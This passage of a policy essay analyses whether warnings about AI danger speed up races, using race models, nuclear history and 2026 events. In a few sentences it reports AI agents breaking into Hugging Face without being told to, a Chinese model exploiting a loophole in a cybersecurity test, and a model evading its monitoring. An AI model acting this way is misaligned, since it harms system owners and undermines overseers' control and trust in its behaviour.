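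The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel, because the warning came from the people who would have had to organise the work. President Harry Truman announced in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Five weeks later the General Advisory Committee (1949), scientists and engineers who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether to begin an all-out effort to build this far larger weapon. All eight members present opposed the effort, although they thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years.

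The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee objected that the hydrogen bomb's destructive power had no inherent limit and that a few large explosions might spread radioactivity around the world. Six members, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the chairman, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought that the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

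The majority argued that American work would not deter the Soviet Union from trying to build a hydrogen bomb, and that if the Russians succeeded, the existing stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparably effective reprisal. In the model's terms, they thought the gap between leading and following was small, while the advocates thought it was enormous. Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes the advocates' view that Soviet success was a matter of time and that giving up the weapon would be like surrender. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told Time that he was "very unhappy" to conclude that the country should build the bomb, but that losing the arms race intentionally would mean losing "our liberties".

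Truman also faced pressure from Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission told him in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that a congressional subcommittee had returned from visits to two laboratories enthusiastic about an immediate programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent him a recommendation too. He had already made up his mind when three senior officials came to advise him on 31 January 1950, according to an article on Oxford University Press's blog. The meeting took seven minutes. Truman wanted to know whether the Soviets could build the bomb, and his advisers believed they eventually could.

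Truman's public reason that day was that the country had to be able to defend itself against any possible aggressor (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950). He said work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March, according to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort. By then British police had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

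The timing suggests that the Soviet atomic test set off the decision, not the advisers' warning. The warning failed to stop the programme, but there is no sign that it sped the programme up. Both sides did, however, argue from the bomb's destructiveness, which opponents saw as a reason not to build it and advocates as a reason not to let the Soviet Union alone have it. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because the advocates feared that an enemy would use the weapon deliberately, whereas in Tan's model the danger is a failure that harms everyone.

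Building the superbomb first may have been less urgent than its advocates thought. York, who had directed one of the laboratories that developed the weapon, later estimated that if the United States had held back, the first Soviet superbomb test would most probably have come in 1957 or 1958, and at worst in 1955, when it actually took place. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet weapon, believed that Stalin would have pressed on whatever the Americans did. The two views are compatible, since Soviet designers could have kept trying and still taken longer without an American example to learn from.

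### The founding of the AI laboratories

People who feared advanced AI helped found or fund several of the companies now racing to build it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the industry, collects many of their statements in the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. The statements show that fear did not keep these people out of the race. It is harder to establish whether fear led them to join, and the evidence differs by company.

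Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to create AGI. A year later Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century". Shortly before founding the company, Hassabis and Legg had spoken at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference on the promise and danger of AGI. The conference's founders included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and the investor Peter Thiel, who gave DeepMind $1.85 million. This is good evidence that people worried about AGI helped DeepMind get started, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's founders built AI because they thought others would do it less safely.

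OpenAI's reasoning is documented more directly, in an email Sam Altman sent Elon Musk in May 2015. Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman had previously written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He and Musk founded OpenAI with several others that December, and the email became public when Musk sued the company.

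Altman was proposing a project to a wealthy man known to fear AI, so he had reason to emphasise the argument most likely to persuade him. The founders may also have wanted scientific glory, influence or a chance to work with the field's best researchers. But Altman made the argument in private, before the company existed, so it is better evidence of motive than a mission statement published later.

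Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it existed largely because it thought safety researchers needed to work on the most advanced systems. This claim is weaker than saying Anthropic must win, since a company could study such systems while staying slightly behind. Tan goes further and attributes to Amodei the argument that Anthropic must race to the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. In 2022, however, concern about safety led Anthropic to use its chatbot Claude for safety research and hold back its public release until after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.

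Musk announced xAI in July 2023, four months after signing an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cannot have caused him to found the company, because he had registered it in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. Scher and colleagues report that he joined the race because he believed it would happen even without him. That belief explains why he thought abstaining would be useless, but to have a reason to compete, he would also need to think his system would be better than the others. He did claim that an AI designed above all to seek the truth would be safer, although xAI also gave him a commercial rival to OpenAI, which he had left in 2018.

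Altman suggested in 2023 that the warnings had helped cause the race. He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. Torres accepts that Altman was partly mocking a critic, but agrees with him. Torres thinks there would probably be no race to AGI without the people who most feared it.

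Altman would know why he started OpenAI, but we can't tell from his remark whether Yudkowsky's warnings persuaded him that a careful builder had to come first, or only that AGI was possible and important. Torres's larger claim is hard to support. Neural networks made striking progress in 2012, and within about a year Google and Facebook had both hired leading researchers in the field. Both companies had ample commercial reasons to do so and would probably have competed anyway. People who feared AI may still have made the race start earlier or added companies to it.

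### Hurrying to build the defence

Another form of the argument doesn't require the developer to be safer than its rivals. If criminals or terrorists use AI to attack people, developers can say they must hurry to build AI that protects the public. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine that a terrorist has used AI to make a devastating biological weapon. They suggest that AI companies might then ask to rush ahead with a better pandemic defense system. If the terrorist had tricked an AI model into helping, the companies might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the solution was a smarter one.

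This is a prediction by two opponents of the industry, not a record of what any company has done. But the reasoning has some force. Suppose attacks do 60 units of harm a year to society until a defence is ready. Hurrying would bring the defence forward by six months, but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would do 500 units of harm. It would then prevent 30 units of harm and add an expected 25, so it would be worthwhile. If the attacks did only 40 units of harm a year, hurrying would prevent 20 and wouldn't be worth the risk. Evidence that people can misuse AI therefore strengthens the case for hurrying, while evidence that developers can't control their own systems weakens it.

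The argument assumes that defenders need a more capable general model, but often they may need something else. A model might design a vaccine in a day, but companies would still have to test and manufacture it. A hospital with outdated software needs someone to install existing fixes. A specialised tool might also provide much of the protection without advancing the race to build more capable general models. If the new model leaks or its safeguards fail, attackers gain the same capability as defenders.

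Biological research provides an example of a defensive response that carried its own danger. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the United States greatly expanded its research on dangerous pathogens, which gave more people access to them. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial and some scientists questioned the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the defensive programme.

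### Rivals who each think they are the safest

In a race between two developers, at most one can have the safer system. Suppose each puts its own chance of safety at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8, while the true figure for both is 0.85. The correct advantage of leading is 75 whether D is 500 or 1,000, but each developer estimates it at 130 in the first case and 180 in the second. Their mutual distrust therefore distorts the decision more as the danger, D, grows.

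The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic shows how this distrust can add competitors. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first, and some of his employees later left to found Anthropic as a company more focused on safety. Each group may have had good reasons for its doubts, but every new company gave the existing ones another rival to worry about.

A developer's opinion of its own safety is also suspect because people who want money, fame or an interesting job have a reason to believe that their employer is the responsible one. Those who stop believing it may leave, so the staff who remain will tend to be the most confident. Grace compares developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint anyway and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob.

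Tan points out that real differences in safety arise when developers invest different amounts in safety research, so a saviour premium need not be a delusion. Independent tests could show whether a difference is real. The results would discourage a developer from racing if it turned out to be no safer than its rival, but encourage it if it turned out to be much safer. A developer's commitment to safety can also change. OpenAI's founders had worried about the dangers of AGI, yet in May 2024 the company disbanded a team devoted to the safety of future AI systems after both of the team's leaders resigned.

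Even honest and unbiased developers could cause trouble if each can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose none of five developers has a system safe enough to deploy, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it does. If their errors are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will deploy, compared with 36 percent if there were only two developers. The most optimistic developer determines whether an unsafe system is deployed, even if most developers judge correctly.

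Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should give weight to the fact that others have held back. This advice is hard for an AI developer to follow, because a competitor's delay may mean that it has found a danger or merely that its model isn't ready. The saviour premium, which Tan presents as a version of the curse, is a distinct problem because it requires each developer to fear what the other will do. The curse can arise from errors of judgement alone, without any rivalry.

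Rushing can also remove the safety advantage that was supposed to justify it. In Tan's formula, with a learning rate of 1 per year, raising a system's chance of being safe from 80 to 90 percent takes about eight months. If a developer skips those months to beat a rival whose system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, its own system will be no safer than the rival's, and its saviour premium will fall to zero. A careful developer's lead is therefore worth having only if it comes from something other than skipping safety work.

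People who favour a careful leader can answer that, besides deploying first, it can study dangers that appear only in the most advanced models and show governments and competitors which precautions are practical. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order suggests that Anthropic influenced the other two, although governments were also asking all three for such policies. When Amodei urged the industry to slow down in September 2026, his words probably carried more weight because he headed a company that had something to lose from a slowdown.

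These benefits may justify staying near the frontier, but they don't require a developer to reach it first. If a lead is meant to allow time for safety work, the developer must at some point give up some of the lead to do that work. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next flagship model gave up some of its lead, whatever the company's reason. In Tan's formula, again with a learning rate of 1 per year, six weeks of safety research would raise a system's chance of being safe from 80 to about 82 percent.

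## Warnings taken as news that a decisive capability is near

People who hear a warning about a dangerous technology also learn what the technology can do. If an AI system could black out a country by accident, somebody could probably use it or its successor to do so on purpose. A government that hears about the danger may decide that it also needs the system soon.

The reasoning has three steps. A system that can do great harm must be very capable, so evidence of harm is evidence of capability. A capability that powerful must be worth a lot to whoever controls it. And if a rival's system already has it, or nearly has it, winning is closer than it seemed. A competitor that accepts all three steps raises its estimate of the value of winning (V), expects somebody to win sooner, and invests more in being first.

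The inference from a warning to a decisive capability can fail at each step. A poor model can do great harm if people trust it with something important. If a hospital let one set drug doses and patients died, other hospitals would learn about the need for supervision but would have no reason to think a decisive capability was near. Some destructive capabilities are also of little use to their owner, such as a germ that would infect the attacker's own population. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed real skill, but OpenAI had not told them to use it there, and a developer may gain little from a skill it can't direct.

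### When the prize and the danger grow together

Tan's payoffs show what happens when the inference succeeds. The table starts from the earlier base case, in which V = 100, a disaster causes a loss of D = 500, and the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe.

| Belief after the warning | Leader | Follower | Leader minus follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 30 | −50 | 80 |
| Disaster is twice as bad (D = 1,000) | −20 | −100 | 80 |
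| Disaster is twice as bad, prize is half as large again (V = 150) | 25 | −100 | 125 |
| Disaster is twice as bad, prize is twice as large (V = 200) | 70 | −100 | 170 |
| As in the row above, but the system is only 80 percent safe | −50 | −200 | 150 |

As before, if a competitor expects its rival to deploy, D cancels out of the gap between the payoffs from leading and following. Any rise in V therefore strengthens its motive to lead, however much the warning raises D. If a competitor trusts its rival to wait, leading becomes more attractive than it was before the warning only if V rises by more than a ninth of the rise in D. In the third row, V rises by slightly less than that, and the leader's payoff falls from 30 to 25.

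The last row is probably closest to how people read a real incident, because an incident usually suggests that systems are both more powerful and less safe. Leading now loses 50, so a developer would prefer to stay out of the race if its rival did too. But if its rival is going to deploy, being first is worth 150, nearly twice as much as before the warning.

The same effect makes alarm less likely to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. In the earlier example, with W = 100 and D = 900, the game changed once the chance of disaster passed W/(W+D), or 10 percent. If a warning doubles both W and D, it only raises the stakes, because the threshold is still 10 percent.

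### Attention and proof that something works

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm. One is the attention hazard, the risk that a warning draws people to a dangerous possibility they had overlooked. This can happen even when the facts have been in libraries for decades. An attacker has countless methods to choose from, and finding out which ones work takes time and money. If officials and experts publicly agree that one method frightens them most, they do part of that work for the attacker. Bostrom adds that the better defenders become at identifying their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

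Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible sometimes makes it more likely that somebody else will manage it. Suppose a weapons programme would cost 20 and, if the technology works, have a 30 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100. The programme is worthwhile only if the technology has at least a two-thirds chance of working. A government that puts that chance at 20 percent won't fund it. When a rival demonstrates the technology, the government's estimate rises to nearly 100 percent and the programme becomes worthwhile, although the prize and the cost haven't changed. If the demonstration also shows which methods don't work, and so cuts the cost to 12, a 40 percent chance would have been enough.

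Secrecy doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom also gives technological leaders a reason to go slowly. If secrecy can keep a country only about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemies, inventing new generations faster won't lengthen its lead, and both sides will sooner have weapons that make war more destructive. A leader that responds to a warning by hurrying may therefore provide the next proof that such weapons are feasible.

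His paper catalogues these hazards and deliberately leaves open how common or serious they are compared with the benefits of spreading information.

### What competitors learn about each other

Competitors can also learn from a warning who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the effect of that knowledge. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without a disaster.

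Abandoning all precautions always adds 1 to a team's score. Skipping precautions can easily decide the race when μ is small, but differences in capability usually matter more when μ is large. The model also includes enmity, e, which is how bad a team considers a rival's success as a fraction of how bad it considers a disaster. At e = 1, the team considers both equally bad.

How much safety teams choose depends on what they know:

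- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each chooses μ/(en), where n is the number of teams.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1).
- If everyone knows every team's capability, the winner chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

In each case, safety cannot exceed 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

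| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team can't tell whether a gamble would help it win or ruin a race it was already winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers in 2026 know much more than those researchers did.

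Whether openness is safer than secrecy depends on the row. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams gamble, so the danger comes from races between two weak teams. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. As μ grows, races between two weak teams become rare but close races remain fairly common, so openness becomes riskier than secrecy. In the first row, however, publishing everyone's capabilities cuts the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 percent. The paper's summary, that more information increases the danger, therefore does not always hold for the change from private to public knowledge.

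In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a number called decisiveness measures how reliably the better performance wins. With a lead of 0.1 on the same scale, a state wins 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 88 percent when it is 20. In the example the paper plots, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger when they learn they are close.

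Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries kept publishing results about fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb would take, and the United States was spending heavily. A warning that a decisive capability is close could likewise make effort seem more likely to pay off, while also revealing who is ahead. In this model, openness does harm when those two effects combine.

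In one version of the model, the loser's system can also cause disasters. This fits AI because developers run risky tests long before anyone has won. If both states contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses only 55 percent as much safety as it would if the winner's choice alone mattered. The exception is when they would already have chosen the maximum or close to it. States choose less safety because caution hurts only their own chances in the race, while their rival shares the benefit.

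Two of the paper's historical cases involve news about a rival's capability. President Eisenhower had not treated satellites as urgent before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States then gave its satellite programme priority and had a satellite in orbit within four months. In the same period, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans could not check the boast, so they hurried to build their own missiles. The boast was false, and by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because other motives, including national prestige, also favoured speeding up.

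Both models deal with news of capability and leave out warnings about danger. They hold the harm from a disaster constant and assume that every team understands what its precautions achieve. A warning about danger would act by changing enmity, e. Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −100, which makes e 0.5. With two teams, μ = 1 and everyone's capability public, the chance of disaster is 42 percent. If a warning persuades both teams that a disaster would be worth −300, losing seems mild by comparison, e falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster drops to 23 percent. If it also persuades them that winning is worth 300, e returns to 0.5 and the chance to 42 percent. If it attracts a third team as well, the chance rises to 53 percent.

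Knowledge of capabilities can also help competitors reach an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the Armstrong model to firms that can promise to give away part of any enormous profit. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, so the winner's system is 30 percent safe. If both firms pledge half the prize to certain causes, and regard a gain for those causes as only 40 percent as bad as a disaster, safety rises to 48 percent. On a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.38 and the other firm's from 0 to 0.14. Bova and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities often widens the range of deals firms would accept, and that firms gain most from these deals when the competition is most dangerous. The deals still require firms to believe that the winner will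 pay.

### The Soviet bomb

In May 1940 *The New York Times* reported that uranium could release enormous amounts of energy and that German scientists were working hard on it. The article drew little attention in Washington. But George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, mailed it to his father Vladimir, an eminent geochemist in Moscow. Vladimir then persuaded the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up a uranium commission that summer.

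Most Soviet work on nuclear fission stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger, was by then serving in the air force. Early in 1942 he visited a university library in Voronezh to look for Western responses to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American fission specialists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on an atomic bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one.

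Flerov's inference was correct and illustrates the effect Bostrom describes, since American scientists had withheld their papers to keep Germany from learning anything. But Flerov's letter probably didn't matter much, because in the autumn of 1941 spies had sent Moscow the British conclusion that a bomb was feasible, which was much better evidence than the absence of published papers. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942 and made the physicist Igor Kurchatov its scientific head early the next year.

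The programme that followed was small. At the end of 1944 Kurchatov had about a hundred scientists in his laboratory, while the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a committee with sweeping powers to build a bomb. The project grew to employ hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners, and tested its first bomb in August 1949. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history, that Stalin had not taken the bomb seriously as a factor in world politics until Hiroshima.

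The Soviet leadership had heard for almost four years that a bomb was possible, but it moved to an industrial effort only within two weeks of seeing one used. The end of the war in Europe in May had also freed people and materials. Klaus Fuchs had passed on details of the American design, and an official American history of the project, published six days after Hiroshima, described which methods of producing the explosive material had worked. These changes made the bomb easier to copy, but they don't explain why the Soviet leadership moved so quickly after Hiroshima.

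The comparison suggests that the scale of a response depends heavily on the kind of evidence. A newspaper story led to a commission, and spies' reports, perhaps with some help from Flerov, led to a laboratory. The industrial programme came after Hiroshima, a demonstration that no government could doubt. Expert statements about AI are more like the newspaper story than like Hiroshima.

### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

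At the end of 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. It held an April 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, discussed chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that the group had become aware of them only when its enemy drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that they could be made simply from easily available materials.

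This is an unusually clear case of an attention hazard. Governments had built biological weapons for decades, and Zawahiri, a trained surgeon, already knew that germs kill people. By his own account, the warnings gave him the idea that these weapons were powerful and within his reach. Nobody knows which warnings he had in mind, but American officials had issued prominent ones. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city.

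The project that followed began with a budget of a few thousand dollars. Al-Qaeda later set up a laboratory in Afghanistan and tried to obtain anthrax, but it had no usable biological weapon when American forces arrived in late 2001. The group might also have thought of biological weapons without the warning, because the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had tried to make them earlier in the decade and had killed people in Tokyo with nerve gas in 1995. The memo is therefore good evidence that a warning can start a weapons programme, though only weak evidence that it can make one succeed.

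Zawahiri was a newcomer with little money and no programme to accelerate, whereas the leading competitors in AI are already spending vast amounts on their programmes.

### From extinction warnings to national security

The economist Tyler Cowen applied the argument to AI in June 2023, in *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*. He was responding to a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety and signed by many AI executives and researchers, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Cowen predicted that the word "extinction" would shift responsibility for AI from ordinary regulators to the national security establishment, whose priority is to defeat foreign adversaries. He argued that security officials doubt anyone could police an international limit on AI, so the more people call AI immensely powerful, the more those officials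 will insist that American technology must stay ahead.

Cowen did not believe that AI posed a risk of extinction, and he favoured American dominance, so he did not object to the result he predicted. His argument about institutions doesn't depend on either opinion, but it does assume that security officials had not already concluded that AI could decide the balance of power, and American officials largely had. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and he put computing, including AI, among the most important. The next month the government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Both steps came before the release of ChatGPT and more than seven months before the extinction statement, though the statement may have given such officials a new argument.

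### Eric Xu and the risks that China cannot feel

Xu's remark in September 2026 comes closer to the full chain of reasoning. American developers were reporting dangers that Chinese developers apparently had not met. Reuters, in a report carried by bdnews24, quotes him as saying that the risk Americans can perceive may be one that "AI model providers in China cannot". He concluded that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they felt it too.

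His stated purpose was unusual because he presented danger as something to catch up with. According to Huawei's own account of the press conference, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), Xu added that Chinese developers might then come to feel as the leading American ones do. He also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks. Read charitably, he may have meant that developers can't make a system safe until they have seen how it fails. But American rivals will respond to a competitor that reaches the frontier, even if it did so to learn about the dangers.

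It is doubtful that much of this came from the warnings. In Stan's account (*‘Speed up their pace’*, 2026), Xu began with the Americans' massive computing power, which he already knew about. Huawei also has a commercial interest in Chinese developers moving faster, since it is the main domestic supplier of the equipment they train on. But Xu said the same day that Huawei couldn't make enough of that equipment to meet demand, so some of his listeners could not have sped up even if they had agreed with him.

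His premise is also open to question. Stan quotes Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who agrees that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. But a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint gives examples of similar trouble in Chinese systems. According to the American firm Frontier Security, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its environment during a cybersecurity test. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, warned in a paper co-written by its chief executive that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". If the column is right, Chinese developers can already feel the risks at their present speed.

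Xu's position fits the private-information case in the race models better than the public one. He thinks outsiders can follow the progress of the mostly open Chinese models but perhaps can't tell how advanced the American ones are. A competitor would then know that it is behind but not by how much. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams and e = 1, a team that knows only that its own capability is 0.4 chooses a system that is 20 percent safe, while a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 80 percent. If the weaker team could see the other's capability, it would realise that it could not win by cutting safety. Fuller disclosure by the American companies might therefore lead a rival that is far behind to take fewer risks, although it would have the opposite effect on one that found it was close.

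### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed time to repair their systems before a wider release. The warning was also a demonstration of capability, because anyone who believed the model was too dangerous to release had to believe it was very capable. A spy agency could easily imagine how it might use such a tool.

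The most visible early American response was defensive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to discuss the danger to the banks' systems. One would expect this from officials who took the warning as news about their own weaknesses. The meeting doesn't show what intelligence agencies concluded, and they are the most likely to see the model as something worth acquiring.

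Chinese thinking is harder to infer from public statements. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* noted that President Xi Jinping distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" in his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and thought this might indicate greater worry about AI behaving unpredictably. The speech came three months after Anthropic's announcement, but the timing alone doesn't show that Mythos influenced it.

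A government may draw different lessons from warnings about different kinds of danger. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* judges that proposals about losing control of AI are unlikely to gain support in China, but that proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks have better prospects. Governments may therefore find it easier to act together on warnings about misuse. These warnings also provide the most information about usable capabilities, because they describe what a person could deliberately do with the system.

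### What a warning adds to a product launch

A warning speeds up a rival in this way only if the rival learns something from it. Suppose that experts are three times as likely to issue a warning when a decisive capability is within reach as when it isn't. A competitor that put the chance at 20 percent should then raise its estimate to 43 percent. One that began at 50 percent should move to 75 percent, and one at 90 percent to 96 percent. If a programme is worthwhile only when the estimate is above two-thirds, as in the earlier example, only the second competitor changes its decision, because the first remains unconvinced and the third had already started its programme.

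The American and Chinese leaders of the race resemble the third competitor. Developers publish test scores with almost every new model and usually claim that it is the best in the world at something. Rivals can try many of these models by buying access or, if the models are open, by downloading them. A rival that has done so learns little about capability when an executive calls AI dangerous. It learns even less if it suspects the executive would say so anyway, because talk of danger makes the product sound powerful.

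A warning can still add information when it concerns abilities that developers don't advertise, such as breaking into Hugging Face. An incident also shows what a system does outside a test designed to make it look good, and a developer that admits to an embarrassing failure is more believable than one that announces a record score. Warnings also reach people who never read test scores, such as ministers, generals and investors, some of whom control far more money than the engineers who already knew about the capability.

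The effect is therefore likely to be strongest on those who have not yet joined the race or are still deciding how much to spend. They might be governments without a large AI programme, or small groups looking for a weapon, as al-Qaeda was. In the Armstrong model, each new competitor adds to the danger when all capabilities are public, so new entrants could increase the danger even if the leaders don't change their pace.

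A developer can reduce the risk by choosing what to publish. It can report that a model evaded its monitoring, and how often, but send the technical details of how it did so only to the people who can fix the problem. It would be harder to stop publishing dangerous results altogether, because competitors now expect to see them and might take a sudden silence as a sign of secret work, as Flerov did.

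## Hurrying to finish before expected rules arrive

A warning about AI can lead a developer to hurry even if the developer doesn't believe it. An executive who thinks the danger is imaginary may still expect frightened voters to demand limits and legislators to pass them. If the limits will apply only to later systems, the company gains by training a model, releasing it or buying chips for it before they take effect. The company is then trying to pre-empt a regulator rather than a less careful rival, so even a company with no rivals could be tempted to do it. In either case, the company may save time by cutting safety work.

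### When hurrying pays

Suppose a company plans to release a model in 12 months, and each month there is a 1 percent chance that a binding rule takes effect. The chance that the rule takes effect before the release is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11 percent. If public alarm raises the monthly chance to 5 percent, it rises to 46 percent. The company can cut that to 26 percent by releasing in six months instead.

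Suppose also that being covered by the rule would cost the company 40, finishing six months early would cost 5, and a model released before the rule is permanently exempt. All these numbers are invented and don't describe any real law.

| Monthly chance of a rule | Rule comes first, release in 12 months | Rule comes first, release in 6 months | Expected saving from hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 6% | 2.2 |
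| 5% | 46% | 26% | 7.8 |
| 11% | 75% | 50% | 10.0 |
| 30% | 99% | 88% | 4.2 |

The benefit of hurrying exceeds the loss in the two middle rows. At 1 percent, the rule is too unlikely to matter much. At 30 percent, it will probably arrive before even a hurried release. Developers therefore have the most reason to hurry when alarm makes a rule likely within about a year, and less when alarm brings one within a few months.

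The result also depends on the exemption. If the exemption is temporary, so that an early release saves 20 instead of 40, the expected saving at 5 percent falls to 3.9 and hurrying is no longer worthwhile. If the rule applies equally to old and new models, an early release saves nothing unless the company can do something that regulators can't reverse. For example, it could publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. People who had downloaded them could keep using the model whatever the law later required.

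### Forests, oil and fish

Some of the best evidence that people hurry to beat rules comes from landowners in North Carolina. Under the Endangered Species Act, American landowners may not damage the habitat of an endangered species living on their land, but they may cut down the trees before the animals arrive. The red-cockaded woodpecker needs old pines, so an owner can keep it away by felling pines while they are still fairly young. In the model that Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, set out, an owner gains by cutting early if

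chance of restrictions × loss under restrictions > cost of cutting early

By some estimates, a single woodpecker colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber. For example, if the restrictions would cost $100,000 and cutting early costs $5,000, cutting early pays once the chance of restrictions passes 5 percent.

To test the model, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned forest plots, including 385 that their owners harvested between 1984 and 1990. They compared plots with many woodpecker colonies nearby to plots with few, allowing for the value, age and species of the trees. The chance that an owner would harvest a 50-year-old stand was 44.1 percent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 percent with 171. Trees in areas with many colonies were also 2.5 to 3.3 years younger at harvest than trees in areas with few.

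A small average change may hide large changes by a few owners. One landowner, Ben Cone, began cutting his pines at 40 years instead of 80. In the Sandhills region, where 84 woodpecker colonies lived on private land in the early 1980s, Lueck and Michael estimate that early felling removed enough habitat to support another 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions.

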